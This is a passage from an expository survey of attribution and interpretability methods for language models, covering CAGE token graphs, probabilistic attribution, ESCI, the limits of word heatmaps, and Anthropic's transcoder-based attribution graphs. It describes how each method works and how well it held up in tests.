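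For longer outputs, Huang and Chan tested the maps at every fifth output token and averaged the results. They used two such datasets, one of questions about why things happen in short stories and one of biographies. Grad-ELLM did not come first in any of the eight comparisons, which covered two datasets, two models and two tests. It led overall in the removal test on Llama 3.1 8B, but without a dataset of yes-or-no questions, attention weights, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT would all have had higher averages.

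To explain a phrase or a whole answer, researchers often add up the scores for its tokens. Each output token then counts equally, so a long digression can outweigh the part the reader wants explained.

Another option is to score whole sentences, which makes the grid much smaller. As with word pieces, adding the token scores favours longer sentences, while averaging them can hide a single high score.

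### What a direct map misses

Suppose a user asks a model, "Ann buys 3 red and 4 green apples at 2 dollars each. How much does she pay?" The model writes, "She buys 7 apples, so she pays 14 dollars." A reader wants to know which words in the prompt led to "14".

Let "14" draw 0.8 of its weight from the "7" that the model has already written and 0.2 from "2" in the prompt. Let "7" draw 0.5 each from "3" and "4". A direct map uses only the weights that lead straight from the prompt to "14". Following the chain through "7" gives a different result:

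| Prompt word | Direct influence on "14" | Influence including the path through "7" |
|---|---|---|
| "3" | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| "4" | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| "2" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The direct map colours only "2". It correctly describes the last step, since "7" and "2" are enough to work out 14, but it leaves out the two numbers that produced the 7.

Adding up the direct maps for the whole answer would include "3" and "4" again, with 0.5 each from the map for "7". But the sum doesn't show whether "14" depends on "7". If the model also remarked that red apples are sweeter, and the map for one token of that remark put all its weight on "red", then "red" would get 1.0, the highest score in the prompt, even though it has nothing to do with the price.

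### Token influence graphs

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) proposes a way to follow such chains. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph with a node for each prompt token and each generated token. Arrows run from earlier tokens to the generated tokens they influence. Walker and Ewetz call this an attribution graph, a name that other researchers use for graphs of a model's internal features.

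CAGE does not have its own way of measuring influence. It starts from an existing method, such as integrated gradients:

1. For each generated token, score all earlier tokens, including those the model generated itself.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each generated token's scores by their sum, so that its incoming weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply the weights along every path from a prompt token to the output token of interest, then add up the paths.

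If A is the table of weights from step 3, with a row for each token and all zeros in the prompt rows, the total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influences, A² the paths with one token in between, and A³ the paths with two. The series ends because influence only runs forward. Another formula in the paper, taken literally, stops after one intermediate token, but this one covers paths of any length. The prompt's scores for one output token always add up to 1, as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 do. For an output of several tokens, CAGE adds up their scores.

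Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because negative weights make the totals change sign and cancel out along the paths. As a result, the map can't show words that counted against a token.

Making the weights add up to 1 hides how strong the influence was, as does colouring each text on its own scale. If the model would have written a token regardless of the prompt, because of what it learned in training, the graph still attributes the whole token to the text before it.

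Multiplication assumes that a token or sentence passes on everything that influenced it. This is doubtful for whole sentences. The generated sentence "Ann buys 7 apples" could draw on one prompt sentence for the name and another for the number. Even if the final answer uses only the 7, CAGE gives part of the credit to the prompt sentence with the name.

### How much the graphs improved the maps

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct maps on two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion. They needed tasks in which the model writes several sentences, because CAGE gives the same result as a direct map when the output is a single sentence. All scores were for sentences, not words. The three datasets were:

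- Facts, in which the model lists three of nine claims from the prompt, and the map explains two of the three.
- Math, which has word problems of at least three sentences, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted among them as distractors. The map explains the last sentence of the answer.
- MorehopQA, which has questions that take several steps. One asks for the number of letters between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. The model has to identify the film, find its director, Martha Coolidge, and count the letters in "arth".

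On Math, they measured coverage, the share of the problem's original sentences that receive roughly equal parts of the total score. With four original sentences, an equal part is 25%, and a sentence counts as covered if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5%. They also replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability. A smaller area is better because it means the probability falls faster.

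These are the Math results for the larger Qwen model:

| Method for measuring influence | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion area, direct | Deletion area, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.406 | 0.399 | 0.223 | 0.218 |
| Sentence removal, change in all next-token probabilities | 0.423 | 0.446 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
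| Sentence replacement by another language model | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Sentence removal, drop in the output's probability | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

CAGE helped most where the direct map had poor coverage. It made little difference to integrated gradients, whose direct maps already had better coverage than the other methods reached with CAGE. But with CAGE, integrated gradients did worse than three of the other methods in the deletion test, so which method is best depends on the measure.

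Across all four models, CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The "average gains of up to 40%" in the paper's summary refers to this coverage result on Math. In the deletion tests, CAGE won all 120 comparisons, but by smaller margins, averaging 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets. Some wins were tiny, such as an area of 0.184 instead of 0.185. The 120 results are not independent, because each pair of maps was scored with two related deletion metrics on the same dataset.

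Coverage depends on which sentences a person would need to solve the problem. It therefore measures plausibility, and it penalises even an accurate map if the model relied on one sentence much more than the others. The deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, although cut-up prompts are as much of a problem here as they are for classifiers. These tests support the claim that CAGE is better at ranking prompt sentences by their effect on the output's probability.

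The tests delete only prompt sentences, so they do not test the paths between generated sentences. A graph could rank the prompt sentences well even if its arrows between generated sentences were wrong. In one Facts example, CAGE gave a high score to a claim that the model had already listed, and Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has used. But CAGE passes credit to that claim whenever the sentence repeating it has a positive weight. Changing that sentence and letting the model continue would test their interpretation more directly.

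They also tested versions of CAGE without the second and third steps, on 100 MorehopQA questions for each of two Qwen models. With sentence removal on the 8-billion-parameter model, the deletion area was 0.186 for the full method, 0.212 without dividing by the sum, and 0.214 with negative scores left in as well. The direct map had 0.241, so following the chains helped even without these steps. The paper concludes that leaving out either step consistently worsens the results, but with attention times integrated gradients, the area was slightly better without the division (0.346 instead of 0.351).

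### Comparing the prompt with its alternatives

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, from May 2026, gives each prompt token a single score for the whole response. It compares the probability of the response to the actual prompt with its probability when the token at that position is unknown:

score = ln [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with one token unknown) ]

Shilpika and colleagues replace the token with each token in the model's vocabulary in turn, rather than deleting it, and average the resulting probabilities. They weight each replacement by its probability given the rest of the prompt, which they calculate from the model's next-token probabilities.

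Suppose only two tokens fit a certain position. The actual token has a probability of 0.6 and gives the response a probability of 0.30. The alternative has a probability of 0.4 and gives the response a probability of 0.05. The response's average probability is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, so the actual token's score is ln(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41. A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, if the token were unknown.

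The method can give a low score to an essential token if the rest of the prompt makes it predictable. If the actual token has a probability of 99%, its score can't exceed ln(1 / 0.99), or about 0.01, even if every alternative would make the response impossible. "York" after "New" could get a score close to zero for this reason. Shilpika and colleagues therefore also measure how uncertain the model is about the token at each position. A score near zero at a predictable position suggests that the rest of the prompt already implies the token, while the same score at an unpredictable position suggests that the token hardly matters to the response.

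The score covers all response tokens together. In the apple example, "3" and "4" would get credit for making "7" more likely, but the map would not show whether "7" led to "14".

The evaluation was small, covering seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each map explained one response. Shilpika and colleagues compared their scores with those from five other methods on six of the models, and report that theirs did better or about as well in most cases.

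One of their examples shows how a map can lead to a useful edit. The prompt began with the word "Passage", followed by a sentence about the Cassini space probe and a question asking when it was launched. Llama 3.2 1B gave the right year, 1997, but in a muddled response with stray punctuation. The token "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence" in its place. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" made the response more coherent, as did changing it to the nonsense word "Passentence". These reruns support the negative score, though only for one prompt and one model.

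Trying every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of computation. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 50-token prompt, the formula requires five million versions of the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable replacements, but they have not yet tested this.

### Scoring sentences without access to the model

Only people who can run a model themselves can get its gradients and attention weights, and many commercial models return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes ESCI, a method that trains a separate model to estimate which prompt sentences influenced a chosen sentence of the response.

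The first part is a stand-in for the language model. It trains on 20,000 examples of prompts and the language model's responses, and learns to recognise which belong together. The training contrasts these pairs with prompts answered by people or other models, and with mismatched parts of prompts and responses.

A second network then learns to select prompt sentences. Training rewards a selection if the stand-in rates the selected sentences as compatible with the chosen output sentence and the remaining ones as incompatible. A small penalty discourages the second network from selecting too many sentences.

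Training both parts took about 30 hours on two graphics processors. After that, ESCI needs no further access to the language model. A version of LIME for sentences needs 1,000 responses from the model for each prompt it explains. ESCI was trained on 20,000 examples, so it uses the model less than LIME does once there are more than 20 prompts to explain.

Rezaee and colleagues worked with three language models and two datasets, one of questions from the public and one of biographies written from lists of facts. They tested faithfulness on the biographies, with two of the models. They had each model write a new biography from only the selected facts and another from only the remaining facts. A further model judged how well each new text supported the original sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results below are the score with the selected facts minus the score with the others:

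| How the facts were selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME for sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The same model, asked which facts mattered | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Similar wording in fact and output | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI did almost as well as LIME with much less computation per prompt. The paper reports that ESCI also beat the models' explanations of their own output, but in this test it did so only for Llama. On two other measures of how much of the original sentence survived, simply matching the wording did much better than ESCI. Measured by similarity of meaning, the differences on Llama were 0.240 for matching and 0.023 for ESCI. Measured by the probability of the original sentence, they were 0.725 and 0.124.

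The test also favours methods that select more facts. Selecting 14 of 15 facts leaves the model with almost everything in one case and almost nothing in the other, so the difference will usually be large. Random selection picked few facts, which may explain its negative results. Huang and Chan corrected for a similar problem by making all methods keep the same share of the text, but Rezaee and colleagues let the number of selected sentences vary.

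For the questions from the public, the researchers compared ESCI's choices with those of other language models. This measures agreement rather than faithfulness. One user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five." The response began by talking about a box of cookies. For one sentence of the response, ESCI gave the instruction a score of 0.82 and the question 0.18, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 0.20 and 0.80. Either scoring could be reasonable, because the question determined the subject and the instruction probably led to the cookies.

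ESCI's scores come from patterns across thousands of responses, and Rezaee and colleagues describe them as observational rather than causal. A prompt sentence can get a high score because similar sentences usually appear with similar answers, even if the language model did not rely on it for this answer.

### Between the written tokens

These methods were tested on very different scales:

| Method | What the map explains | Access needed | Evaluation |
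|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | One output token at a time | Gradients and attention | Five datasets, mainly two models |
| CAGE | Any part of the output, including paths through earlier output | Depends on the method used to measure influence | Three datasets, four models, up to 500 examples for each combination |
| Probability comparison | The whole response | Next-token probabilities | Seven prompts, eight models |
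| ESCI | A chosen output sentence | Text only | Two datasets, three models; faithfulness on one dataset and two models |

These methods all relate words in the prompt to words in the output. Even CAGE's graph contains only text, and Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. An arrow from "3" to "7" stands for everything the model computed, across all its layers, between reading "3" and writing "7". A model that had memorised 3 + 4 = 7 could therefore have the same graph as one that worked out the sum.

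The written text may not contain the steps that mattered. When a transformer writes "14", it can use the hidden states at all earlier positions, and these can hold more information than the words at those positions. The model might have worked out the price while processing the question, then written "7 apples" because explanations usually include such a step. The hidden state at "7" could also contain the price per apple, although the token is only a number.

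One way to check is to change "7" to "8" in the model's answer and let the model continue. If it now writes "16", the written number affects the result. If it still writes "14", it probably got the information from somewhere other than the written number. Neither outcome shows how the model multiplies.

Removing a token is similarly ambiguous, because it takes away the token's own information and also changes the attention weights, so the model may draw on different parts of the remaining text. Huang and Chan separate these effects by running their tests twice, once with the attention weights recomputed and once with the weights from the original text. With the original weights, the change in the output comes mainly from the missing information. This narrows down the cause, but the result is still one number per token and doesn't show how the hidden states turned "3" and "4" into "7".

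## What a heatmap leaves out of the intermediate computation

Very different computations inside a model can produce the same heatmap, even if every score on it is correct.

### Paths that cancel out

A word usually affects the class score through many hidden units at once. Suppose a film-review network has one unit for thrillers, which reviewers in the training data liked, and one for gloomy language, which they didn't:

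class score = 1.5 × thriller − 1.5 × gloom

The word "dark" raises both units by 1, so one path from the word to the score adds 1.5 and the other subtracts 1.5. A gradient adds up all the paths, counting each as the product of the rates of change along it:

gradient for "dark" = 1 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1.5) = 0

"Dark" stays white on the map, just like "film", which affects neither unit. Taking the absolute value of the gradient, as Li and colleagues do, doesn't help, because the gradient has already combined the paths. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients also give "dark" a score of zero.

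Zero correctly measures the effect of "dark" on this score, but it hides the network's two responses to the word, which matter in other reviews. If "comedy" switches off the thriller unit, then "dark" lowers the score of a "dark comedy" by 1.5, while "film" still has no effect.

Partial cancellation is hard to avoid, even if exact cancellation is rare. In a network with two hidden layers of 60 units each, 60 × 60 = 3,600 paths lead from each number in an embedding to the class score. If some of them add 40 in total and the rest subtract 39, the word gets the same pale colour as a word with a single path that adds 1.

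### Two networks with the same map

The function that gave "bad" different colours under different methods was

f = −0.5n − 2b + 3nb

where n is 1 if the review contains "not" and b is 1 if it contains "bad". There is more than one way to build a network that computes it. Network A gives each word a score, −0.5 for "not" and −2 for "bad", and adds a correction of +3 when both occur. Network B has a detector for each of three patterns, and no text can contain more than one of them:

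f = −0.5 × n(1 − b) − 2 × b(1 − n) + 0.5 × nb

The first detector responds to "not" without "bad", the second to "bad" without "not", and the third to the pair. Multiplying out the brackets gives Network A's formula, so the two networks agree for all values of n and b. For the review "not bad", they compare as follows:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts that make up the score | −0.5, −2 and +3 | +0.5 |
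| Class score | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Integrated gradients for "not" and "bad" | +1.0 and −0.5 | +1.0 and −0.5 |
| Class score without the unit for the pair | −2.5 | 0 |
| Class score after changing the weight −2 to −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The last row could matter to a developer who thinks the model scores "bad" too negatively and halves the word's weight. Halving the weight also makes "not bad" much more positive in Network A but leaves it unchanged in Network B. The two heatmaps are identical, so they don't show this difference.

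Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values can't tell the networks apart either, because they only use the model's outputs. A gradient does go through the hidden units, but the result doesn't depend on them. If a network computes h from x and then f from h, the chain rule gives

df/dx = df/dh × dh/dx

and the product is the same for every h that leads to the same f.

Sundararajan and colleagues require that a method give the same scores to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, a property they call implementation invariance. They reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the input, which has nothing to do with how the network is built. Training can also produce different weights for the same function, depending on the random start, and they don't want the scores to change as a result. This makes sense for a user who wants to know what a network does,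 but a method with this property can't show how the network computes its output.

"Every input" includes values that no real text has, such as a word at half strength. Replacing 3nb with 3n²b in the formula doesn't change the scores of the four possible texts, the leave-one-out scores or the Shapley values. But integrated gradients changes to +1.5 for "not" and −1.0 for "bad". The integrated gradients maps differ only because the two networks compute different scores for half-strength words.

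### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) may be a counterexample, because it computes its scores by going back through the hidden units, and those scores can depend on how the network is built.

Suppose both networks use ReLU units. Network A detects the pair with ReLU(n + b − 1). Network B has the same unit, plus ReLU(n − b) for "not" alone and ReLU(b − n) for "bad" alone. The two networks still give the same scores for all four texts. For "not bad", LRP gives +1.0 and −0.5 in Network A. In Network B, only the unit for the pair is active, so LRP gives each word half of its 0.5 points, or +0.25. As a result, "bad" is blue on Network A's map and pale red on Network B's.

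These two ReLU networks differ for half-strength words, but Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the networks agree everywhere:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1 − ReLU(y))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(y))

The networks f and g differ only in where they subtract 1. For x = 3 and y = 1, both output 1, and integrated gradients gives x a score of +1.5 and y a score of −0.5 in both. LRP, with the rule that shares constants equally, gives +2.5 and −1.5 for f, but +2 and −1 for g. DeepLIFT also gives the two networks different scores, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a fault in both methods.

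The finished map doesn't show what caused this sensitivity, which may limit its use to someone studying the computation. A word-count classifier with a weight of +0.25 for each word would have the same LRP map for "not bad" as Network B, although it has no unit for the pair. In Network A, LRP assigns 3 points to the unit for the pair before dividing them between the words. The usual heatmap shows only the words' scores, so it leaves out the score for the pair unit.

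### A concept that is not in the text

A word heatmap colours only the words in the prompt, so it can't show an intermediate step that involves something the prompt doesn't mention. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person might first think of Texas and then of its capital, Austin. If a model does the same, its hidden states represent Texas at some point, but the heatmap can't show this because "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

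Scores for pairs of words don't solve this problem. A high score for "capital" and "Dallas" together would show that their combination matters, but not that the model used Texas as an intermediate step in combining them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that they have not addressed the logic a network uses.

### Pictures of hidden states

In the paper with the gradient grids, Li and colleagues also drew the hidden states themselves, showing the state for a phrase as a strip of 60 coloured bars, one for each number in the state. Adding "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" to a phrase made a few of the numbers stronger. Adding a negation reversed some of them, though this pattern was less clear.

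They then used t-SNE, which places long lists of numbers on a flat plot so that similar lists lie close together. "Not nice" and "not good" appeared among the negative words. "Not bad" was closer to the negative words than to the positive ones, so the network had not simply learned that "not" reverses whatever follows. Such a plot lets a user examine how the network combines "not" and "bad", whereas a word heatmap only colours the two words separately.

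The hidden state changes with every word, so a user can also ask when a particular change happened. Li and colleagues tracked the states for two sentences, each with two clauses joined by "though". The difference between the states shrank at the last words, "interesting" and "boring". They took this as a sign that the clauses have competing effects and the stronger effect prevails. Adding "although it had bad acting" to "I like the movie" moved the state towards the negative region, while adding a concession after "I hate" left the state about as negative as before.

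These plots cover a few phrases that the researchers chose, and t-SNE reduces 60 numbers to two, which loses detail. They also show only what the hidden state contains, and a classifier could ignore some of the differences between two states.

The coloured cell activations from Karpathy and colleagues show something narrower, such as whether the network is tracking an open quotation at a given character. Their models predicted text one character at a time. When one predicts a closing quotation mark, a salience map might highlight the opening mark 200 characters earlier, but it wouldn't show how the network kept that information until it was needed.

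Karpathy and colleagues compared their LSTMs with n-gram models, which use only a fixed number of preceding characters. They traced the LSTMs' advantage to long-range structure in the text, which makes it plausible that cells that track quotes and brackets are useful. One could test this by changing a cell's value and checking whether the network still closes the quotation.

### Searching for the same pattern elsewhere

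A picture of a cell usually shows one text, chosen because the pattern looks clear there. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, present an interactive program for finding out whether the pattern holds more widely. The user works in three steps:

1. Mark a phrase and set a threshold. The program selects the hidden units whose activity stays above the threshold during the phrase.
2. Search a large collection of texts for passages where the same units are active.
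3. Compare the matching passages with labels such as the part of speech of each word.

If someone marks a noun phrase and the search mostly returns other noun phrases, the selected units may be tracking noun phrases. If it returns a mixture, they probably aren't. A user can therefore look for other places where the network does the same thing, while a word heatmap covers only one prediction for one text.

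Strobelt and colleagues first drew the hidden states as a heatmap, then switched to a line for each unit. They found that heatmaps became unwieldy with many units, and that position shows a value more effectively than colour. A heatmap also suggests that neighbouring units are related, although their order is arbitrary. Their program is for people who design or train networks, not for those who only use the predictions.

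*Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP* (Koupaee and Wang, 2018) describes LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis, the latter a 2018 program for models that turn one text into another. According to the paper, such programs let users explore the role of individual units, how the units interact, and how different settings affect a model's performance. Users can't explore these things with a static word heatmap. Even with the interactive programs, showing that a unit caused an output requires an experiment on the model.

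### Salience for hidden units

Researchers can also apply salience methods to hidden units instead of words. Multiplying each unit's activity by its gradient gives +1.5 for the thriller unit and −1.5 for the gloom unit, which shows the two paths from "dark". For "not bad", the unit for the pair scores 3 in Network A and 0.5 in Network B, so the scores distinguish the two networks.

Koupaee and Wang say that computing salience for each layer and each filter of a convolutional network is possible but could produce a great many heatmaps. Their network has 100 filters, and they chose instead to show the filters' outputs directly, with a row for each word and a column for each filter.

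To support this shortcut, they rank parts of speech by importance. In film reviews, adjectives ranked first and adverbs second, whether importance was measured by the filters' outputs or by gradient-based salience. But these rankings are averages over the whole test set, and two methods can agree on adjectives in general while disagreeing about the words in a particular review. The filters' outputs don't depend on the label, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against it. Each filter in their main network covers only one word, so none can detect "not bad" as a phrase.

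For a large language model, even computing the scores can be a problem. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. Direct logit attribution measures what an attention head or hidden unit adds directly to the class score, but misses its effect through later layers. Activation patching replaces the component's activity and measures the change in the output. This captures the indirect effects too, but requires a separate run for each component.

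Their method, LTP, scores the input tokens, attention heads and hidden units with one run and one backward pass. It starts from the list of numbers that the model uses to compute the chosen token's class score, and passes it back through simplified versions of the layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, they tested the token scores by setting embeddings to zero. They subtracted the result for removing the top tokens from the result for keeping only those tokens, so a higher total is better:

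| Method | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

LTP had the best total each time, though attention did slightly better in the removal half of the test on the first two datasets. These results are for input tokens and have the usual weakness of deletion tests. A faithful score for a hidden unit would show that the unit matters, but not what it represents.

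### Replacing hidden units with features

Many hidden units respond to several unrelated things, so labelling them one by one doesn't work well. One likely reason for this overlap is that models represent more concepts than they have units. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic present a method for splitting the units' activity into features that are easier to label.

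Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has a part called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a stand-in for all the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It contains millions of features, and each one takes its input from the hidden state at one layer. If x is the hidden state at layer k, the activities of that layer's features are

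aₖ = JumpReLU(Wₖ x)

where JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. A feature can contribute to the MLP output in its own layer and all later ones. The estimated output of the MLP in layer m is therefore

D₁ₘa₁ + D₂ₘa₂ + … + Dₘₘaₘ

Training adjusts the tables W and D to bring these estimates close to the real outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and an average error of 21.7%.

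*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) explains why connecting layers in this way helps. If every layer had a separate transcoder, each transcoder would tend to learn its own version of a feature that persists through the network, so one signal would appear as a series of duplicates. In tests on an 18-layer model, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

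### From features to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues call the result an attribution graph. It has nodes for the input tokens, the possible outputs and, unlike CAGE's token influence graph, the active features. It also has error nodes, which make up for the transcoder's errors on this prompt.

To draw the arrows, Ameisen and colleagues copy the attention weights from the original model and keep them fixed. One feature's effect on the next is then linear, and the arrow from feature s to feature t has the value

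activity of s × gradient of t's input with respect to s

This applies gradient times input at every step, instead of once from the words to the output. In the film-review example, "dark" would have one arrow to the thriller unit and another to the gloom unit, so the +1.5 and −1.5 would stay separate.

Even short prompts can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the less influential nodes, using the same kind of sum over paths as CAGE. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

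Researchers label a feature by looking at texts in which it is active, with colours showing how active it is at each token. Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by a cell's activity in the same way, so the method still uses word heatmaps that show activity inside the model. The labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues initially thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

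### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

A good word map for "Austin" would probably highlight "capital" and "Dallas", and perhaps "state". But that highlighting fits two explanations. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Editing the prompt doesn't show which is right either. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" and the model answers "Sacramento", it could have worked out that Oakland is in California, or it could have memorised a link between Oakland and Sacramento.

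The graph has a group of features for Texas between the prompt and the answer. The main arrows are:

- from "Dallas" to "Texas"
- from "capital" to "say a capital"
- from "Texas" and "say a capital" to "say Austin", and from there to the output "Austin"

The graph also has arrows that lead directly from "Dallas" features to the answer. It therefore supports both explanations, with a two-step route and a shortcut operating in parallel.

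This is still a graph of the stand-in model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of the normal value. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features they had found in the prompt about Oakland:

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" becomes less active and "say a capital" hardly changes; the model names other state capitals |
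| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" becomes less active and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The replacement is the strongest evidence because the prompt still contained "Dallas", and a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have output "Sacramento". The result also matched a specific prediction, whereas many kinds of damage could stop a model from producing "Austin". Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger change.

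Lindsey and colleagues held some of the model's activity fixed during these tests, so certain effects on other features agree with the graph by design. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important check. But these changes don't show how much of the normal answer comes from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut.

### A rhyme and a sum

In another example, the concept missing from the heatmap is a word the model has not written yet. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

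A heatmap for "rabbit" could highlight "carrot" and "grab it", but it couldn't show that the model had already represented possible endings for the line before writing "His". Lindsey and colleagues found planning features like these in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the features needed to detect planning.

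The graphs can also show some of the intermediate steps in addition. A word map of "calc: 36+59=" can colour only those characters, but Ameisen and colleagues found separate routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku that together produce the answer, 95. One uses the last digits, 6 and 9, and leads to a sum ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, including one with a feature for sums near 92.

When the researchers inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The last digit was wrong but the tens digit was still right, which supports the existence of separate routes. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the specific wrong answers. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added 9 to itself, but inhibiting the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that using 6 twice would produce.

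### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they don't show how often a model works in the ways described. Even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Attention is the largest gap in the graph. The graph treats attention weights as fixed, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, and a word heatmap could show nearly as much. The graph omits the interesting step, in which the model finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt".

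The same happens with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph connects the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Error nodes can also hide the computation. They affect other nodes, but nobody can interpret them, and no arrows lead into them. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, almost all nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

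The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but features for a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. A graph of the answer about Jordan won't include the suppressed features unless a researcher already suspects that they matter and adds them.

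The problem of Networks A and B can also arise in the graph, because a transcoder learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs and can do that by a different route. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from separate transcoders had features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other from layer to layer. The graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a shorter path instead. The shorter path is easier to follow, but if the model uses the longer one, the graph shows the wrong mechanism.

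Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs match the original 18-layer model. They compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the model. The rankings by these two measures had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they made the same change in the model and its stand-in, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over more layers, so a single arrow between nearby layers is more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

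The graphs are also hard to read. Even after the program removes the weaker parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. The diagram of the Dallas prompt is a simplified version that the researchers drew by hand.

### Tools for other models

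Outside researchers can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are not public. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library they can use to run similar tests on open models. Hanna and Piotrowski developed the library in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, mentored by two of the researchers behind the original graphs. Anthropic released it along with graphs the company had not yet analysed, and invited others to study them.

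*circuit-tracer* calculates the effect of each active feature, error node and input token on the other features and the output. According to its project page, users can also set features to any value and see how the output changes. This lets them test an arrow in the graph on the model itself. They first need a transcoder for the model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for working with cross-layer transcoders and their graphs at scale.

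*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (August 2026) extends the method to linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states to detect a concept. The graph starts from the concept the probe detects instead of a word in the output. A researcher with a probe for Texas could find which features produce its signal, even when neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "Texas".
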